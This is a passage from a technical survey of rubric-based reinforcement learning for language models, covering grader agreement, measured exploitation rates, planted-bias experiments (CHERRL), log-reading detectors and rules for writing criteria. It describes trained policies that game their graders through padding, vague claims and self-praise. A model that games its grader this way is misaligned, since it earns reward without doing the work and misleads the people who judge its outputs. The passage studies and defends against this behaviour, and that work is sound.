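In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into long, grammatical essays full of rare words but without coherent meaning. Commercial scoring programs gave some of these essays high marks. This result is consistent with the earlier agreement figures, because those came from essays by students who were trying to make sense.

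A policy in training can exploit a grader as Perelman did, but without a theory of how the grader works. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains a feature that always earns false credit. A check of 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, and even in a huge sample, the feature would lower agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points. If training then spreads the feature to 60% of answers, and the grader is 90% accurate on the rest, the grader's overall accuracy falls to 36%.

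Some rubric studies acknowledge the limits of such checks. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 verdicts. All the answers came from one model, and the paper warns that the result may not hold for other models' outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise compared their panel with experts on answers from GPT-4 models, not from the policies they had trained. They take the result as evidence that the panel can apply rubrics in general, a reasonable but weaker claim.

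### Other evidence for validity

Educational measurement treats agreement as only one kind of evidence. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, also cover the content of a test, the reasoning behind the responses and grades, whether the parts of the test fit together as intended (internal structure), the relation of scores to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. A developer could look for the same kinds of evidence for the four-criterion rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question. That rubric rewards the 150 mEq dose, the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, and the recognition of severe acidosis, and penalises endorsing all 780 mEq within four hours.

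To check coverage, the developer could ask several specialists, before showing them the rubric, what a good answer must contain. They would probably mention repeating the blood tests after the first dose, watching for low potassium, and treating the cause of the acidosis. The rubric includes none of these, and the developer would not discover the omissions by checking whether a grader agrees with physicians on the four existing criteria.

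Coverage also depends on where people will use the advice. Hisada and colleagues found that HealthBench criteria contained emergency numbers, drug formulations and insurance rules from outside Japan. When they adapted the criteria to Japan, the grader's verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same criteria twice. The ranking of the 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a developer who looked only at the leaderboard would have missed the problem.

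Showing that a grader reached its verdict for sound reasons is harder, because it may credit the right answer for the wrong reason. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict, but caution that language models can produce these after the fact. Controlled edits to the answer provide more convincing evidence. If the developer changes "150 mEq" to "1,500 mEq", the verdict on the dose should change from met to not met. If the developer instead changes it to three ampoules of 50 mEq each, the verdict should stay met. A grader that gives the wrong verdict after either edit is probably matching words or numbers without working out the dose.

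Scores should also relate to things outside the rubric. Ideally, answers with higher scores would lead to better treatment. A developer could study this in simulated cases, where a wrong dose harms nobody. An easier test is to remove the patient's weight and blood results from the question. A model cannot calculate the dose without them, so if its answers still score well, the rubric is mostly rewarding good guesses.

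Buckley and colleagues ran a test of this kind by giving GPT-5 only the opening words of medical cases and scoring its answers with their trained grader. On four of five management questions, the model reached at least 80% of the maximum score from the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of the case. Buckley and colleagues point out that some of the questions may have given away important details, but they also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses more than clinical reasoning. Their grader had been trained to match physicians' scores, so closer agreement with those scores would not have fixed such a flaw.

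The effects of use matter more for a training rubric than for an ordinary exam, because the rubric changes the work it scores. After training the policy on many questions like this one, the developer could test it on cases where the patient needs a much smaller dose of bicarbonate, or none. If the policy still recommends 150 mEq, it has learned the answer the rubric rewards instead of how to treat acidosis. The developer should also check whether answers have become longer or more confident without becoming more accurate. An agreement study that ends before training begins cannot detect either effect.

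## Does a grader stay accurate on outputs trained to satisfy it?

To find out whether a grader stays accurate during training, someone has to recheck its verdicts as the answers change. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in four training runs. By the end of training, most of the new credit a cheap grader gave was undeserved. A stronger grader also made mistakes, but no more often as training went on.

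The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with rewards from GPT-4o-mini and one with rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and kept all other settings the same. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel that regraded the answers.

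### Error rates before training

The researchers first tested candidate graders on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions per subject, using the panel's majority vote as the standard. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False credit: medicine | False credit: science | Missed credit: medicine | Missed credit: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
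| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the false-credit figures false-positive rates, which usually means the share of failed criteria that a grader wrongly credits. But the three figures for each subject add up to 100, so the errors here are shares of all verdicts, and the usual rate is higher. On the test questions, the panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available score in medicine and 30% in science. If the panel also rejected roughly 75% of the medicine criteria and 70% of the science criteria in the table's sample, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 14% of the failed criteria in medicine and 28% in science. For GPT-OSS-120B,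 the figures would be 6% and 8%.

On the same assumption, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked about half of the failed medical criteria as met. A Qwen3 model of the same size assigned all the rewards in Goel and colleagues' experiment with research plans.

### The exploitation rate

A policy can gain reward by improving its answers or by benefiting from the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two by looking only at newly credited criteria. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject:

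$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the training grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. If the panel is split on two of the other six, those two do not count as errors, so the rate is probably an underestimate.

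With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies wrote better answers according to the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

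The rate can rise without the policy finding more errors to exploit. If the policy gains six criteria honestly and four through grader errors between two checkpoints, the rate is 40%. If honest gains later fall to two while gains through errors stay at four, the rate rises to 67%. At that point most of what the policy learns from the grader is wrong, whatever the cause of the rise, but the rate has to be read alongside the panel's own score.

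In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. In the science run it rose only from 0.30 to 0.35, all in the first 200 steps. The training grader's score kept rising in both runs.

As a check outside the panel, GPT-4.1 applied HealthBench's own criteria to 1,000 questions. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but their published scores give 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at the end. Each configuration was run only once, so the timing of the peaks could be partly chance. The difference between the two graders is more reliable because it appeared in both subjects.

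### Three recurring grading errors

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples in the table are invented and use the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
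|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours and a repeat blood test afterwards | The dose, but no repeat test |
| The grader infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | Explains that too much bicarbonate can make the blood too alkaline | "Give bicarbonate with caution" |
| The grader accepts a related point | 29.4% | Warns that potassium may fall as the acidosis improves | "Monitor electrolytes closely" |

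The grading instructions already ruled out credit for partly met criteria, so a clearer instruction alone will probably not prevent the first error. Grading each criterion in a separate call may not help much either. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried this on medical answers with expert grades, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

Splitting the criterion itself may work better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that graders given a compound question often focus on its most prominent part. For work by coding agents, it replaced the question of whether the work was correct with three narrower ones, about the task requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave 75% to 76% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78%. The gain is small, but splitting a criterion takes little effort because the rubric's writer does it only once.

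GPT-4o-mini made far more of these errors than GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have learned an unusual trick. Answers that touch on many relevant points without stating them precisely can benefit from all three types of error at once, and longer answers have more chances to do so. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. Language models identified and sorted the errors, so the exact proportions are less reliable than the general pattern.

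### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three leading models may be too expensive for some developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside grader. At each checkpoint, the policy sees the rubric in its instructions and writes ten answers to each of the 300 test questions. A program then compares how probable the policy finds each word of those answers (strictly, each token) with and without the rubric:

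$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ln p(\text{token} \mid \text{question}) - \ln p(\text{token} \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The difference in log probability is ln 0.25 − ln 0.50 = −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.40, the difference shrinks to −0.22. As the average difference approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it.

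The signal depends on the quality of the answers the policy writes when it can see the rubric. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the panel scored these answers 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science, far above anything the policy achieved without the rubric, and their quality stayed high throughout training. The gap therefore measures how close the policy has come to the good answers it can already write when it sees the rubric. Learning to satisfy a careless grader does not bring the policy closer to those answers in the same way.

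Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the gap stopped improving around the middle of training, while the training grader's score showed no sign that training should stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak, whereas choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward left it 0.45% to 1.81% below.

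The gap was therefore a good indicator of the peak, but the peak was not much better than the final checkpoint. A stopping signal would be more useful in a run with a steeper decline, such as the science run in the Rubric Dropout experiments, where the reference score fell by more than 20 points, but nobody has shown that the gap works there. The gap may also be less useful for a policy that cannot answer well even with the rubric, because the target would then be poor.

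### Adding a known bias to date the onset

An ordinary grader has many flaws, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy exploited and when. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a flaw on purpose. Its system, CHERRL, uses one model to grade the answer against the rubric and another to look for a chosen feature, such as a stock phrase. The policy's reward is the first model's score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. An answer that deserves 0.6 but contains the phrase therefore gets 1.1, more than an answer that deserves 0.9 and lacks it.

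Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four biases, one at a time:

- a lexical bias for particular words or phrases
- a tone bias for polite or blessing phrases
- a self-praise bias for remarks on how well the answer meets the request
- a format bias for a particular structure, such as three labelled sections

The researchers tested each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the onset of hacking to the point when two measures had both crossed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent date.

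Six of the eight runs showed hacking. The last column gives the estimates of a detection agent that read the training logs.

| Tasks | Bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset step (range across thresholds) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
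| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature accompanied good work before hacking began. Suppose 10 of 100 good answers and 20 of 100 bad ones contain self-praise. The odds are 10 to 90 among good answers and 20 to 80 among bad ones, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the feature was equally common in both groups.

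When a feature accompanies good work, training makes it more common even without the bonus, because GRPO reinforces the whole answer. The policy then uses the feature and receives the bonus more often. If the feature mostly appears in poor answers, those answers tend to get lower clean scores, which counteracts the bonus. Within each set of tasks, biases with higher odds ratios took hold earlier, but each comparison covers only three runs, and the pattern does not hold across the sets. The lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio, yet hacking began later there than in two of the HealthBench runs.

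Hacking also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Even 0.3 is a large reward for one phrase when the clean score runs from 0 to 1, so an ordinary grader's flaws may take much longer to exploit.

The two runs without hacking paired the tone bias with VerInstruct and the format bias with HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) supports this explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it, so the paper combines how often each happens into a measure called exposure. Exposure before training predicted which flaw a policy exploited first. Control runs that started without the planted patterns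 showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

A developer could use this before training by sampling answers from the policy and checking how often the grader wrongly credits each suspicious pattern in them. A serious flaw in the grader may be harmless as long as the policy doesn't trigger it. The check only covers patterns that someone has already thought of.

Policies usually exploited a bias quickly once they had found it. The favoured feature became at least 40 percentage points more common over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the format's difficulty, because Qwen3-4B produced the required format in only 66% of trials when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

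Some of the hacking did lasting damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without added bias scored 47.4, but the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. The lexical and tone biases did less harm, with those models scoring 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly above the untrained model.

### Reading the logs for signs of hacking

Because CHERRL shows when the onset occurs, Wang and colleagues could test whether a language-model agent can find it from ordinary training logs. The agent sees the training step, question, answer, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and counts how often that shortcut appears at different checkpoints. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count starts to rise.

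The best version found hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the VerInstruct format run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the range given by the different thresholds. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, also found hacking in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that judged a few answers at each of 16 checkpoints missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores did not help.

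Comparing answers over time seems to matter most, because one polite closing sentence looks harmless until someone notices that nearly every answer now has one. In a development trial, a version of the agent that compared little more than the first and last checkpoints recognised the shortcut but dated it to step 631 instead of 116.

The detector is promising for reviewing finished runs, and its model calls cost about $0.05 per run, but it has not yet been tested for detecting hacking during training. It searched complete logs after training, so it could use late answers to recognise the shortcut. Wang and colleagues also excluded the two runs without hacking from its evaluation, so the results do not show how often it raises false alarms. Its target in every run was one strong bias, whereas the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were more varied and had less of a fixed pattern to count.

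### The cost of a stronger grader

The simplest remedy is a better training grader, but five passes through the 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers to each, require about a million gradings. Regrading 300 answers with all three panel members every 25 steps takes about 17,000 gradings, less than 2% as many. A developer who cannot afford a strong model for the rewards may still be able to afford one to check the cheap grader.

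A smaller grader can also be strong. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost as little false credit as GPT-OSS-120B before training, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used special training to raise a grader's accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0% in a system for questions about images. The verdicts treated as correct came from the combined judgements of several leading models, so the grader may have learned any mistakes those models share.

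*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards and that expensive graders are often unnecessary. The medical run with GPT-4o-mini gives this view some support, since the panel's score improved by more than half before it slipped. The panel's score improved much less in the science run, where GPT-4o-mini had given about twice as much false credit before training as in the medical run. The type of error probably matters as much as the number of errors, since a grader that regularly accepts vague statements trains the policy to be vague.

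The reward could also come from a group of graders, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which treats their disagreement as part of the training signal. This should help when the graders make different mistakes, but less when they fail in much the same ways, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did.

Improving the grader does not make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when GPT-OSS-120B was the grader during training, judges working without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers.

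### Code checks and restricted evidence

For some criteria, a program can make the final decision. In Yu and colleagues' system, a language model extracts a value for these criteria from the answer, such as a number, a time or the position of an object, and code compares it with the correct value. The language model judges only the criteria that code cannot check. For the bicarbonate question, the model would extract the recommended dose and the code would check whether it was close to 150 mEq. A judge would still have to decide whether the answer explains the reason for a partial correction.

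Yu and colleagues also limit the information given to the grader. They withhold the correct value from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy it instead of the value in the answer. They withhold the image from both that model and the judge, because a grader that can solve the problem itself may credit an answer that never gave the solution. *V-Rubrics* (2026) likewise gives its grader the answer and the criterion but not the image.

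To test these safeguards, the researchers wrote 1,000 deliberately bad answers in four equal groups. The adversarial answers used tricks such as describing the correct option in technical language without naming it, or giving a long formula and claiming it simplifies to the right result. The table shows, in per cent, the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers and its false-positive rates on three of the groups.

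| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No restrictions, including on correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No code checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The grader without code checks was the most accurate on ordinary answers, but it gave more false credit than the full system to every kind of bad answer. A developer who compared only accuracy on ordinary answers would have chosen the worse source of rewards. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each group had 250 answers. The full system still gave false credit on 18% of the adversarial checks.

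Code could check about 61% of the criteria in the data for Yu and colleagues' grader, but the share is likely to be much lower for essays or medical advice. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), code checks only surface rules such as length, required words, formatting and counts. The paper also warns that developers may need to audit automatically written checks and run them in isolation.

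Hiding evidence also has a drawback, because a judge without the image cannot detect an error about the image unless the rubric's reference text covers it. For this reason, Yu and colleagues' system still gives the judge a reference text for each criterion that code cannot check. Restricting the evidence therefore works best when the rubric already contains the facts the judge needs.

On three training sets, the trained policies scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies trained with rewards based only on the final answer. But this compares the whole system, including its more detailed rubrics, with a method that has no rubric. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the same rubrics without the safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from more accurate grading.

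## Would a correctly applied rubric be enough?

A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but it still rewards only what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much this matters in medicine, using the policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of their two graders. The three models of the reference panel compared this policy's answers with the untrained model's, both with and without each question's rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

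A separate count that leaves out ties gives similar figures, 86% and 82%. On 304 of the 432 questions in that count, the panel's majority chose the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it.

Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
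|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The other three training runs followed the same pattern. In a comparison of all four, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weaker grader, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger one. But even in the best run, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

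### Rewards for saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that weight went to specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the rest went to lists, disclaimers and style. Criteria about faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6% of the total weight.

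A rubric's writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way for an answer to be wrong, rambling or overconfident. The policy can therefore gain by adding material, and it loses little if some of it is false or irrelevant. As the answers nearly tripled in length during training, the share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of faults they avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and many of those may need only a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

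This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on faults. The policy's limited knowledge could also be a cause, since a model with 7 billion parameters may not know enough to make more claims accurately.

Their results on HealthBench questions don't settle the matter either. The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on these questions. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns faults. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them.

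### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

The judges "without a rubric" still had written standards. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table, described what various scores meant, and stated that an answer with many items and several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are close to a general rubric, and they penalise the kind of answer that training had produced.

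The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not their share. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. A long answer with three false claims out of 30 therefore gets a lower rating than a short answer with one out of 10, although both are 90% accurate. This matters here because Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question's answers at different stages of training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01).

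Whether the longer answer is worse depends on the reader. A patient might be safer with one false statement than with three, while a physician who can recognise the errors might prefer the fuller answer. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask patients or physicians.

The fall in the separate correctness ratings also calls for caution, because when the panel applied the rubrics' own correctness criteria, the share the answers met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%. Those criteria may not have covered the new errors, or the instructions for the separate ratings may have made the judges search harder. The experiment shows that a well-applied rubric and a reasonable general standard can rank the same answers in opposite order. It doesn't prove that the general standard is right, but a developer who also cares about concision and accuracy should not expect these rubrics to protect those qualities.

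### Rules for writing criteria

Few experiments change one feature of a rubric at a time, so the evidence for most rules is indirect. For example, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained on human-written rubrics whose criteria had to be atomic, objective and understandable on their own, and had to cover the task without overlapping. These rubrics worked better on most measures than ones written by a language model, but the comparison does not show which rules helped.

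Limiting each criterion to one claim has fairly good support, because giving credit for partly met compound criteria was the most common grading error in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Even experts write compound criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, includes a rubric for a list of hikes with one criterion that requires headers to be bold, italic and underlined. An answer whose headers are only bold fails this criterion, as does an answer with no formatting.

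Checkable wording should make verdicts more consistent. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports, the models disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving depth. However, a developer who deletes every criterion that graders dispute may remove those about sound reasoning and keep those that reward long lists. Rao and Callison-Burch also found 87% exact agreement on a yes-or-no criterion and 38% to 58% on graded scales. This is weak evidence for yes-or-no criteria, because they tested only one and having fewer options makes agreement by chance more likely.

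A criterion should also state the fact it requires, so that the grader doesn't have to know it. Shao, Asai and colleagues offer some support for this in *DR Tulu* (2025). They trained a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model wrote criteria for each question, either from its own knowledge alone or with the help of search results. After 500 training steps, the trained model averaged 55.6 across four benchmarks with the rubrics written without search and 56.7 with those written with it. A single general rubric for all questions gave 54.8, hardly better than the 54.7 before this training. The search results helped on three benchmarks, but on the fourth the rubrics written without them did slightly better.

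The evidence on negative criteria is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that rubrics need more of them, but Gunjal and colleagues got the same score with and without their Pitfall criteria. Both findings could hold if language models tend to write penalties for faults that the policy seldom commits. In that case, a developer should read the policy's answers before writing the penalties.

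None of these studies tested a length limit by itself, but one is clearly needed. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, training on human-written rubrics raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, from 30.0% to 46.4%. Adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, the win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. A program should measure length, because Rao and Callison-Burch's grader recognised few overlong replies.

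Weights are hard to choose because people often cannot say how much each criterion matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers the weights from comparisons between answers. If a physician prefers an answer that gives only the right dose to one that gives only an explanation and a potassium warning, the dose must weigh more than the other two together. Each comparison rules out more sets of weights, and if no set remains, no weighted sum fits that person's preferences. The paper tests this method on 80 evaluators, with up to eight comparisons each, and concludes that the inferred weights still need a separate check.

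Finally, some criteria should separate good answers from very good ones. Zhang and colleagues' work on high-scoring answers supports this, as does Li, Zhao and colleagues' *RubricHub* (2026), the collection that supplied Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. *RubricHub* adds criteria in much the same way, by comparing strong answers. For instance, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles an unusual input efficiently. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 with earlier rubrics for the same medical questions. But the new rubrics also merged suggestions from several models, so the harder criteria may explain only part of the gain.

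### Rewriting a vague criterion

For the sodium bicarbonate question, a rubric might contain the criterion "Gives a safe, well-explained dose with appropriate monitoring". It combines at least three claims, and the grader has to decide what "safe" and "appropriate" mean. A developer could replace it with these:

| Criterion | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | States the required dose |
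| Explains that correcting the acidosis too fast can do harm | 3 | Replaces "well-explained" |
| Recommends repeating the blood tests after the first dose | 2 | Replaces part of "appropriate monitoring" |
| Warns that potassium may fall as the acidosis improves | 2 | Replaces another part of it |
| Names a blood pH at which to stop giving bicarbonate | 1 | Separates very good answers from good ones |
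| Endorses giving the full 780 mEq within four hours | −9 | Penalises a dangerous error |
| Is longer than 400 words | −2 | Limits padding; a program counts the words |

The weight of −9 is deliberately larger than the combined weight of the positive criteria other than the dose, which add up to 8. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, a short answer that gives only the right dose scores 16/24, or 0.67. An answer that meets every positive criterion but also endorses the full 780 mEq scores 15/24, or 0.63. With a penalty of −3, this dangerous answer would have scored higher than the short one.

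The criteria are illustrative, and a specialist would have to check them. They also penalise only one medical error. An answer that recommends the wrong drug alongside the bicarbonate would lose no points, and the developer might not think of that error until the policy makes it.

### Fixed criteria against gaming

The simplest way to fill such gaps is to add the same few criteria to every rubric. Early in the *AdvancedIF* project, He and colleagues noticed that their policy's answers had begun to include self-praise, such as claims to have followed all the instructions, which misled the grader. They therefore added two criteria, requiring that the answer contain no strange additions, such as long self-evaluations, and that it be complete, with no cut-off last sentence.

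He and colleagues report that these criteria solved the problem and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned without them. They give examples but no measurements. Their method raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, from 51.4 to 58.1 on their benchmark. But the method also included a specially trained grader, so the gain does not show how much the two criteria contributed.

The way they calculated the reward probably matters too. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast could cost it everything. In a weighted sum over 20 criteria, the same boast might cost 5%. He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward and got 58.1 with all-or-nothing scoring and 53.6 with the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark itself uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours the first method. (They also report 55.7 for a mixture of the two, but the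 three category scores they give for it average only 52.8.)

### Criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei and colleagues look for missing criteria during training. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives marks for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Both get full marks, so training on the rubric cannot make the policy prefer the first.

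Their method, OnlineRubrics, works in four steps for each question:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a comparison model, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new weighted criteria.
3. The model merges duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
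4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

$$\lVert g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

Here $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the average update to the policy's parameters under the current rubric, and $g_{\text{full}}$ is the update under a rubric with every criterion that matters. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, which is the most they could change any answer's score. If the missing criteria weigh 4 in total and o3-mini finds one that weighs 3, the limit falls to a quarter. This assumes that the new criterion and its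 weight are right and that the grader makes no errors. A bad criterion could make the updates worse.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in per cent. The first column is the score on a separate set of questions with human-written rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from separate training runs on expert questions in science and mathematics.

| Rubric in training | Human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
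|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| With a fixed list of general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| With new criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| With new criteria from pairs (starting model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria from pairs (previous policy) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

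Criteria from pairs improved on human-written rubrics in every column. The gain in the first column is reassuring because the test rubrics did not include the new criteria, so the policy could not score well merely by learning them. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 when adjusted for length, and the GPQA-Diamond gain of 1.9 points is about four questions. The fixed list had mixed effects, so general criteria like those in *AdvancedIF* may not be enough by themselves.

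### Rubrics that change with the policy

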